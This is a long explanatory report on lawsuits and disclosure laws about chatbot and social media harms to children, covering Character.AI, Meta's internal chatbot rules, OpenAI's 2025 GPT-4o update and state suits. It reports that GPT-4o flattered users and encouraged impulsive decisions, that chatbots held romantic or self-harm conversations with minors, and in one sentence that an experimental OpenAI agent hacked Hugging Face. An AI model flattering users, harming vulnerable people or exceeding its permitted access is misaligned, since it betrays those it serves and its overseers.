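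### Why the Ninth Circuit objected

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. When a law requires speech with particular content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.

Courts are more lenient about laws that require businesses to disclose factual information. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to mention those costs. Under the *Zauderer* test, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the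 state's interest and does not burden the business too much.

California's code did not qualify for that test. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *NetChoice v. Bonta* in August 2024 that the code required companies to give opinions on whether material might harm children. Companies then had to reduce the risk, which the judges thought would turn them into censors for the state. The court applied strict scrutiny and pointed to less restrictive options, such as encouraging content filters and educating parents. The requirement failed even though the reports would be kept confidential. The court upheld the block on assessments but sent other parts of the code back to the trial judge, who blocked the entire law again in March 2025. California appealed.

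This objection applies more to some of the code's questions than to others. It is partly a matter of opinion whether a video about dieting harms a 14-year-old, and a cautious company might remove useful health information to avoid trouble. But a company can measure whether notifications increase the number of teenagers using its app after midnight. A law limited to questions that companies can answer by measurement would be easier to defend, though a court could still object if the law required companies to remove lawful posts based on the results.

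Three weeks later, the same court decided *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A different California law required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and how many posts they had acted against in each. The trial judge had applied *Zauderer* because the reports were about the companies' own policies. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because filling in the report required a company to take a position on politically disputed categories the state had chosen, which went beyond describing a product for sale. The post counts raised the same problem, since companies had to break them down by those categories. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

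### Which disclosures might survive

Later rulings have been mixed. In December 2024 a federal trial judge blocked a California requirement that platforms publish how many minors used them and how many had parental consent for personalised feeds. These figures are factual, but the judge saw no reason why publishing them would reduce children's use of the platforms or the harm it caused. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report on their prices to the state, treating the reports as factual commercial information. A state that wants figures from social media companies will therefore need to explain what they are for.

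It is also unclear whether Mercury's findings would count as "uncontroversial". In 2023 the Ninth Circuit refused to let California require a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators did not share the view behind the warning. A law that made Meta tell users that Facebook causes depression would probably fail for the same reason. A law that made Meta give a regulator the study itself, with its method, results and Meta's explanation of why it considers the pilot flawed, would be easier to defend. Meta would not have to endorse any conclusion, and regulators already demand existing documents in ordinary investigations.

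In December 2020, soon after the pilot, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook and eight other companies to explain, among other things, how they researched user engagement and how their practices affected children and teenagers. The commission's staff did not publish their report until September 2024, and much of its analysis does not identify which company gave which answer.

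## What AI companies knew about chatbots and children

Children may tell a chatbot directly that they are in distress, so the company may be able to learn of it without a survey, by searching its logs for signs of suicidal thoughts. But outsiders have seen far less internal evidence of harm from chatbot companies than from Instagram. Most of the lawsuits over chatbots are recent, and plaintiffs have relied mainly on news reports, families' chat records and whatever the companies have published.

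### Character.AI

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, many of which users have designed. Megan Garcia's son Sewell, who was 14, used it for months before he died by suicide in February 2024. That October, Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google for wrongful death, negligence and product liability, among other claims, Courthouse News reported.

The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot at Google and left in 2021 after Google declined to release it. Garcia alleged that they knew the technology was risky and released it anyway. In her testimony to US senators, Garcia (2025) cited interviews that Shazeer gave in 2023. In an interview that year, he said large companies faced too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. The remark shows that he thought Google was too cautious, but it is weak evidence that he expected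 the app to hurt anyone, because brand risk can mean embarrassment as well as danger to children.

Garcia also testified that she could not see her son's last messages because the company claimed they were trade secrets. The company said it cares deeply about its users' safety and aims to provide a space that is "engaging and safe", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*.

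In October 2025, after questions from regulators and more lawsuits from families, Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. The ban took effect on 25 November. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026. The same month, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The settlement ended Garcia's chance to obtain more internal documents through discovery, so the public record of her case contains serious allegations about weak safeguards but little evidence that the company hid a known danger.

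### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The clearest evidence of concealment comes from Meta. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

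Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the passages had been erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because several departments had approved the rules, which made them the policy for anyone who had to follow them. The document does not show how often the chatbots had such conversations with children.

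Meta had given the public a different impression four months earlier. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its own test accounts, some registered to minors, had drawn Meta's chatbots into sexual conversations. Meta called this use of the product "hypothetical" and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses its chatbots gave to under-18s over 30 days. A small percentage of responses can still affect many children, as with the prevalence figures for Instagram. If such responses occurred at random, a teenager who received 500 responses in a month would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one:

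1 − (0.9998)^500 ≈ 9.5%.

Documents from the New Mexico case, which Reuters reported in January 2026, describe decisions Meta made before it gave teenagers access to its AI companions. In early 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy objected to romantic characters that represented under-18s, and Antigone Davis, the head of safety, agreed. According to the summary of a meeting that February, Mark Zuckerberg wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed. An employee wrote in March that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

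Stone said New Mexico had quoted the documents selectively. He pointed out that they also show Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to prevent adults from creating under-18 characters for romance. The correction is fair, but a ban on explicit conversations with younger users does not rule out romantic ones, which the internal rules allowed.

The documents show that Meta's staff warned of the risk before release, that its private rules permitted part of the behaviour, and that the company publicly played it down. The New Mexico jury's verdict rested on other matters, such as Meta's statements about the safety of Facebook and Instagram, so it was not a finding that Meta deceived people about its chatbots. In January 2026, months before the New Mexico judge ordered limits on its chatbots, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while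 it built a new version with parental controls.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, its model that then powered ChatGPT for most users. By its own account, the company gave good test results more weight than its testers' reservations. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

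OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May. During training, software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score highly. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on whether users had clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the new score favoured agreement. It also reduced the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

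Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that specifically measured sycophancy. It gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions and released the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

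The user trial could not show whether the answers were good for people, because it measured whether people liked them. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users in the trial were also more likely to return to the new version daily, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that it was too prone to keep conversations going. In its own account, OpenAI was candid about the mistake but, if the report is right, left out a commercially awkward detail.

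OpenAI published its explanation within a week, whereas Meta never published the Project Mercury result. But users had already noticed the flattery, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's release process was weak, but not that the company hid a known danger to children. OpenAI's explanation does not discuss children separately.

### The claims about shortened testing

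Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him harmful information, and that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market in May 2024.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a separate lawsuit, details the claim about testing. It alleges that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before Google was due to release a competing model and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. It quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said the testing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best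 way to do it".

These quotations come from press reports, and OpenAI told *The Washington Post* in 2024 that the launch had been stressful for staff but that it had not cut corners. The preparedness team's statement makes it more likely that testing was hurried, but that team evaluates catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Another month of its tests might have shown nothing about how the chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager over several months. It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI had tested long conversations of that kind.

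Florida also links Raine's death to OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission was about the April 2025 update, released two weeks after he died. Plaintiffs can still argue that earlier versions of GPT-4o were too agreeable, but they need other evidence.

According to Raine's parents, OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and nobody intervened. If the figures are right, the company's software detected the danger while he was alive. Employees may not have seen the flags, however, because a system can flag a message without alerting a person. A company that processes millions of conversations may be more at fault for failing to act on its own warnings than for concealing them, and a court could treat that failure as negligence.

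OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. In its November 2025 response, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use. On the day his parents sued, the company had publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This weakens its argument about directing him to help, since a chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line many times and still respond dangerously later in the same conversation.

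### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the number of people is

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million a week.

It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

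These figures do not show that ChatGPT made 1.2 million people suicidal. Many may have been in danger before they opened it, and some may have found help there. The same person can also be counted in several weeks, so multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would greatly overstate the yearly total. OpenAI did not say how many of the users were under 18, the number parents and child-safety regulators would most want.

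OpenAI reported that its newest model at the time responded as the company wanted in 91% of a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the model it replaced. OpenAI had chosen these conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% did not show how many people received a bad response each week. Only OpenAI could calculate that number, and outsiders could not check even the 0.15% figure.

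In October 2026, the company gave newer figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in general. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports the company's figures: nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or building skills, and on average they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it. Neither figure rules out serious harm to a minority. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it at night. If 95% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day and 5% spent 100 minutes, the average would still be 14.5 minutes.

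Laura Zimmerman, who directs research on young people and AI at Common Sense Media, questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers. The company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections, in August 2026. In October, Common Sense Media said some of the protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

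### Grok's images

The evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, mostly concerns pictures. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

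The group based these figures on a sample of 20,000 images out of roughly 4.6 million. Its estimate for children depends on about 100 images in that sample, which gives a margin of error of around 20% even if the researchers judged every age correctly. Musk said in January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors that Grok had made. His statement does not directly conflict with the group's estimate, because an image of a child in a bikini can be sexualised without the child being naked.

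In September 2025 *Business Insider* reported that 12 current and former workers who helped train Grok had come across sexually explicit material, including users' requests for AI-generated child abuse images. Their accounts suggest that xAI could have foreseen such requests before December, but do not show what its managers knew about the new image tools.

xAI restricted the feature in January, first to paying subscribers, and then said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general ordered xAI four days later to stop producing such images. On 26 January the European Commission opened a case that includes whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them. An investigation is not a finding that a company broke the law. In any case, the images were public, so the main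 complaint is about weak safeguards, not hidden evidence. A missing risk assessment would support that complaint, because it would mean the company had not properly looked for the danger.

| Case | Evidence from before release | Evidence from after release | How well established | Evidence of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Founders knew that Google had held back a similar chatbot | Families' chat records | Allegations, settled in January 2026 | Little |
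| Meta's chatbots | Safety staff objected to romantic characters and wanted parental controls | Newspaper tests, then the leaked rules | Meta confirmed the rules; the state quoted internal documents | Substantial, but no court has ruled on it |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers thought that its behaviour felt off | Users noticed the flattery within days | OpenAI's own account | Little; it shows poor judgement |
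| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Staff said that testing was squeezed | Automated flags on Raine's messages | Allegations, partly supported by staff whom newspapers quoted | Disputed; stronger evidence of haste |
| Grok's images | Workers had seen requests for abusive images | Public images and an outside estimate | Press reports, research and official investigations | Little; it shows weak safeguards |

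### Florida and eight other states sue OpenAI

State attorneys general now allege that OpenAI concealed what it knew. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state's attorney general accuses OpenAI of "concealing serious risks" and "suppressing internal safety warnings". Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

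Florida's evidence is not yet as strong as that accusation. The state claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements, and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has not yet proved them. Much of its account of Altman comes from an article in *The New Yorker*. In one episode, he assured the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of a forthcoming model, and the board then learned that the panel had not approved some of them. This would be evidence that he misled the board about safety, but it does not specifically concern children.

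Florida also cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model could give advice on committing crimes. The report helps to prove that OpenAI knew of the risk, but OpenAI published it, so the company was not keeping the risk secret. Florida's better argument is that few parents read technical reports, while many may see an advertisement. The state argues that OpenAI's messages to families about keeping teenagers "safe by default" were misleading, because free users faced no age check and parents received alerts only if they had linked their account to their child's.

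On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They had coordinated, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints. The states argue that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims and designed ChatGPT to flatter users and imitate emotion so that users would depend on it. Some also accuse it of collecting children's data unlawfully. Four of the states rely mostly on consumer protection laws, though Nebraska also cites its design code for services that children use (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*).

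The states took much of this approach from the Meta cases. They compare OpenAI's assurances with the risks it allegedly knew about, and argue that features that encourage long use are dangerous in themselves. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that they also claim OpenAI created a public nuisance. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, twice New Mexico's maximum, so a jury that counted 75,000 violations, as New Mexico's did in its case against Meta, could impose $750 million.

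The lawsuits also cover issues well beyond child safety, including bad tax advice, harm to critical thinking and OpenAI's experimental agents, one of which hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in an incident discovered in July 2026. The states want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are safe. This breadth may make the cases harder to prove than New Mexico's, which was about a narrower set of risks to children.

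Eight states sued OpenAI in October, so far fewer than the 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight states' attorneys general are all Republicans except Arizona's. Other states may still act, since a multistate inquiry was examining, before the lawsuit, whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use and how well its safeguards work for young people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

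Some of the evidence in the states' cases comes from families' lawsuits and should not be counted twice. Iowa's petition cites earlier lawsuits by parents (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*), and Florida repeats passages from the Raine family's complaint. When a state repeats a family's allegation, it gives the allegation more legal force but does not confirm it. New Mexico's case against Meta also began as a set of allegations, and the most damaging documents came out later, in discovery. Nine state courts could now order OpenAI to hand over its files.

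OpenAI said that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. Like Meta after its settlement, it wants any new rules to apply to the whole industry. The incidents in the lawsuits may all date from before ChatGPT for Teens, but the states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

### The coordinated cases in California

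Families and individual users have brought their own cases, many of them in California. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. Several of the cases concern adults. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the court found common questions of law and fact in the cases. Coordination allows one judge to handle the preliminary stages together, but it does not mean that the court thinks the claims are true.

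In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, filed a case that their lawyers expect to join this group. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, said that he had no history of mental health problems, that ChatGPT had drawn him into bleak philosophical conversations over several months, and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If a court accepts this account, OpenAI will find it harder to argue, as Meta did about the plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial, that other problems in his life were to blame. But the lack of another known cause would not by itself prove that ChatGPT was responsible.

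In October 2023, the judge in the California social media cases dismissed the product liability claims, under which a manufacturer can be responsible for a defective product even if it was not careless. She let the negligence claim proceed against all the companies but the fraudulent concealment claim only against Meta, as the *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike* (2024) recounts. The negligence ruling is encouraging for chatbot plaintiffs, but those who rely on product liability will have to persuade a court that ChatGPT is more like a product than a service. Those who allege concealment will need specific evidence of what OpenAI knew and failed to disclose.

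### Are a chatbot's words protected speech?

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit on First Amendment grounds. Courthouse News reported that the company compared the case with earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference". The company argued that the public has a right to receive speech whether it comes from a singer or a chatbot.

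Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, rejected most of the company's motion on 21 May 2025. She wrote that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", according to Legal Newsline. She limited this conclusion to "this stage" of the case. She also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, so it could still raise the First Amendment later.

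The ruling let Garcia continue with most of her claims, including those against Google, but dismissed her claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. The free speech group FIRE criticises Conway's analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Its concern is reasonable, because if a chatbot's answers had no free speech protection, a government could try to control what chatbots say about politics. But a court could protect political answers and still hold a company liable for designing a chatbot that encourages a child to harm himself.

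The settlement ended the case before any court decided whether the app was defective, and whether a chatbot counts as a "product" remained open, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defence in a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and that the widow of one victim says this defence cannot shield the company's conduct. OpenAI also says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

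### Section 230 and chatbots

Section 230 is likely to protect chatbot companies less than it protects social networks, because it covers only information that someone else provided, and a chatbot company's own model writes the replies. Anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information also loses the protection.

Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* describes a counter-argument companies could make, which is that a chatbot works more like a search engine because it draws on what other people have written. This is most convincing when a chatbot quotes or summarises a web page, and much less so when it composes a new message to a lonely teenager about his own life. Character.AI is a harder case because another user may have written the character's personality and opening line, though the model still produces the conversation.

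Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have already rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The Garcia ruling did not reject such a defence. Character Technologies had based its motion on the First Amendment, so Conway did not have to decide how Section 230 applies to text that a model generates.

The answer matters less to the states' claims about what OpenAI told parents because, like New Mexico's claims against Meta, they are about the company's own statements.

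## What AI companies must now disclose, and to whom

OpenAI chose to publish an estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, but not to say how many of them were children. Since 2025, legislators have begun to limit companies' freedom to decide what they disclose, mainly with two kinds of law. Frontier laws cover developers of the most powerful AI models and deal with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Companion chatbot laws deal mainly with suicide, sexual content and users who forget that they are talking to a machine.

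Disclosure rules may not cover a dangerous finding about children. Suppose a large company's testers find, before release, that after several hundred messages a new chatbot stops referring suicidal teenagers to a crisis line and begins to agree with them. Whether anyone outside the company would learn of this depends on where the company operates, which harms the law covers and whether a regulator asks the right question.

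### Which companies and harms the laws cover

| Law | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (frontier) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (frontier) | Large developers of similar models | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
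| California SB 243 (companion) | Operators of companion chatbots | No cap; injured users can claim their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | 1 January 2026; yearly reports from 1 July 2027 |
| New York companion law | Operators of AI companions | $15,000 a day | 5 November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, in most cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
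| Australian industry codes | Online services, including companion chatbots | A$49.5 million | 9 March 2026 |

California was the first state to pass a law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve an AI model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

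The suicide of one child encouraged by a chatbot falls far below that threshold. Sixty such deaths in a year would not reach it either, because they would be separate incidents, and none would obviously be of a listed type. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to bring it close to California's law, so it has much the same gap.

California requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", including some that harm only one person. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is hurt, the company must report it. But a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous answers in an ordinary conversation is not out of its developer's control in the usual sense, because the company can still switch it off or retrain it.

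The companion laws apply to chatbots according to what they do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The size of the model and of the company is irrelevant, so the law covers Character.AI, whose operator is almost certainly too small for the main duties in SB 53. Bots used only for customer service or productivity are exempt. ChatGPT probably does not qualify for that exemption, since many people also confide in it, but a company could dispute whether a general assistant is a companion.

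Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

### Assessment before release

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, covers the model's intended uses, its restrictions and a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) adds that developers must send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These assessments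 cover models that a company is using internally, perhaps months before the public can use them.

SB 53 requires pre-deployment disclosure, and social media companies never had a comparable duty in the United States. But the report has to summarise only catastrophic risks, so a company could comply fully without mentioning the finding about suicidal teenagers. Many developers already publish longer safety reports that cover self-harm, though SB 53 does not require them to keep covering it.

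SB 243 addresses the right harm but requires companies to disclose less evidence about it. Operators may not let a chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring people at risk to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of it on their websites. When they know a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

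Parents can't learn from a protocol how often the chatbot follows it, because a protocol only describes what the company intends to happen. In the hypothetical case, the company could truthfully publish a protocol for referring suicidal users to a crisis line while its own tests showed that the referrals stopped in long conversations. A family could argue in court that the protocol did not satisfy the law because the company knew it would fail, but the family would first have to find out about the tests.

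New York's companion law also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. According to the law firm ZwillGen, six states require operators to publish their protocols, but New York does not. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that New York and Washington both require reminders every three hours. Connecticut and Oregon come closest to addressing the danger in long conversations, because they require operators to use clinical best practice to decide how the chatbot responds if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the first referral.

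California added to its rules in September 2026, when the governor signed a set of child safety bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). These limits may reduce the danger of long conversations even if the public never learns how serious that danger was.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks, which include serious effects on public health. Most large American developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, a company gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model and its risks by the time it releases the model. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

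A company might have to include the testers' finding in that report. The code requires companies to analyse the risks of harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and to consider whether there are other systemic risks. The company could argue that the finding concerns a small group of vulnerable users and not society as a whole. The public would see at most a summary of the report.

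Two other parts of the AI Act concern individuals. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, even to one person. Since August 2026 companies have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, some until December 2027. Those rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and exam marking, so the delay makes little difference to chatbots for children.

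Britain's Online Safety Act requires companies to assess a chatbot's risks if users can share its output with one another or if it searches the web. These duties do not clearly apply to private conversations with a chatbot that has neither feature. Because of this gap, Ofcom could investigate the Grok images on X but said it could not investigate how the standalone Grok app created them. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That could cover a chatbot that encourages suicide, since encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, but much harmful conversation is legal and would not be covered.

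Australia's codes deal more with access than with disclosure. A companion service has to check users' ages before showing them sexual material or content that promotes self-harm. The requirement protects children whether or not the company has studied them, so it reveals little about what the company knows.

### Reports after release

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, and reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

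The public will not normally see California's reports, because incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports are all exempt from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in Meta's audit, because a detailed account of how someone stole a model or got it to help with a weapon could help others do the same. The office will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

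Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. One person's death, or serious harm to one person's health, is enough to count as a serious incident. The code of practice gives a company ten days to report a death after learning that its model was involved.

Suppose a 16-year-old in Lyon dies after months of conversations like Adam Raine's with ChatGPT, and his parents send the company the transcripts. If the company reasonably suspects that its model contributed, it should tell the AI Office within ten days. If the boy had lived in San Diego, neither SB 53 nor SB 243 would require the company to report his death. Even the European duty depends on the company's own view of the cause, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death.

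The American companion chatbot laws rely on yearly totals. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and to describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office must post data from these reports online. ZwillGen writes that Colorado, Hawaii and Rhode Island also require operators to include the number of referrals in a yearly report to the state, and that Colorado, Georgia, Oregon and Washington require operators to publish the number themselves.

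A count of referrals is hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each report 9,000 referrals. If the first had 10,000 conversations in which a user was suicidal and the second had 30,000, the first company's chatbot missed 10% of them and the second's missed 70%. A rising count could mean that more users were in distress, that the software had become better at detecting it, or that the company had more users.

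California's law makes this worse by requiring that the report "include only the information listed". The legislature was probably trying to protect users' privacy, since the same sentence forbids any personal information. But read literally, the restriction also excludes the number of missed cases and the number of users under 18. A company could choose to publish those figures elsewhere, and the legislature could add both to the list without identifying anyone.

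Enforcement of the reporting requirement is also weak. SB 243 lets people sue if a violation has injured them, but parents will struggle to show that a late or incomplete report to a state office injured them or their child. California's attorney general may be able to enforce the requirement under the state's general law against unlawful business practices.

### Questions from regulators

A regulator that can demand information can act before a catastrophe and ask for more than a count. On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used a power to demand information for a study, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

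It asked how the companies measure, test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after release. It also asked how they approve chatbot characters, how they earn money from engagement and what they tell users and parents. Those questions would cover the testers' finding and the objections to romantic characters that Meta's child safety staff made in early 2024.

The weakness is that the public may not see the answers for years. The commission can publish a report, but it has to protect trade secrets, and by early 2026 it had published none of what it received. Its similar inquiry into social media companies took three years and nine months from the orders to the report. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in June 2029. The commission can act on what it learns before then, but parents would have to wait for the report. An order also asks for evidence that exists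 at the time, so a company would not necessarily have to send in a study it completed a year later.

In October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent notices to the companies behind four companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. The companies had to explain how they protect children from sexual conversations and from encouragement of suicide and self-harm, or face daily fines. Three of the four are small companies that the FTC did not include in its inquiry and that no frontier law covers. Including them is useful because a lonely teenager may choose an app that few adults have heard of.

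### Outside audits

Neither SB 53 nor SB 243 requires an independent audit. Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose to what extent it used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but it can comply by reporting that it used none. Some legislators want to require more, and Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* has a separate column for independent audits, alongside those for risk assessments and transparency reports.

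Companies that sign the European code of practice are expected to have independent evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model itself. In Britain, Ofcom can order an expert's report on a company, but only about services that the Online Safety Act covers.

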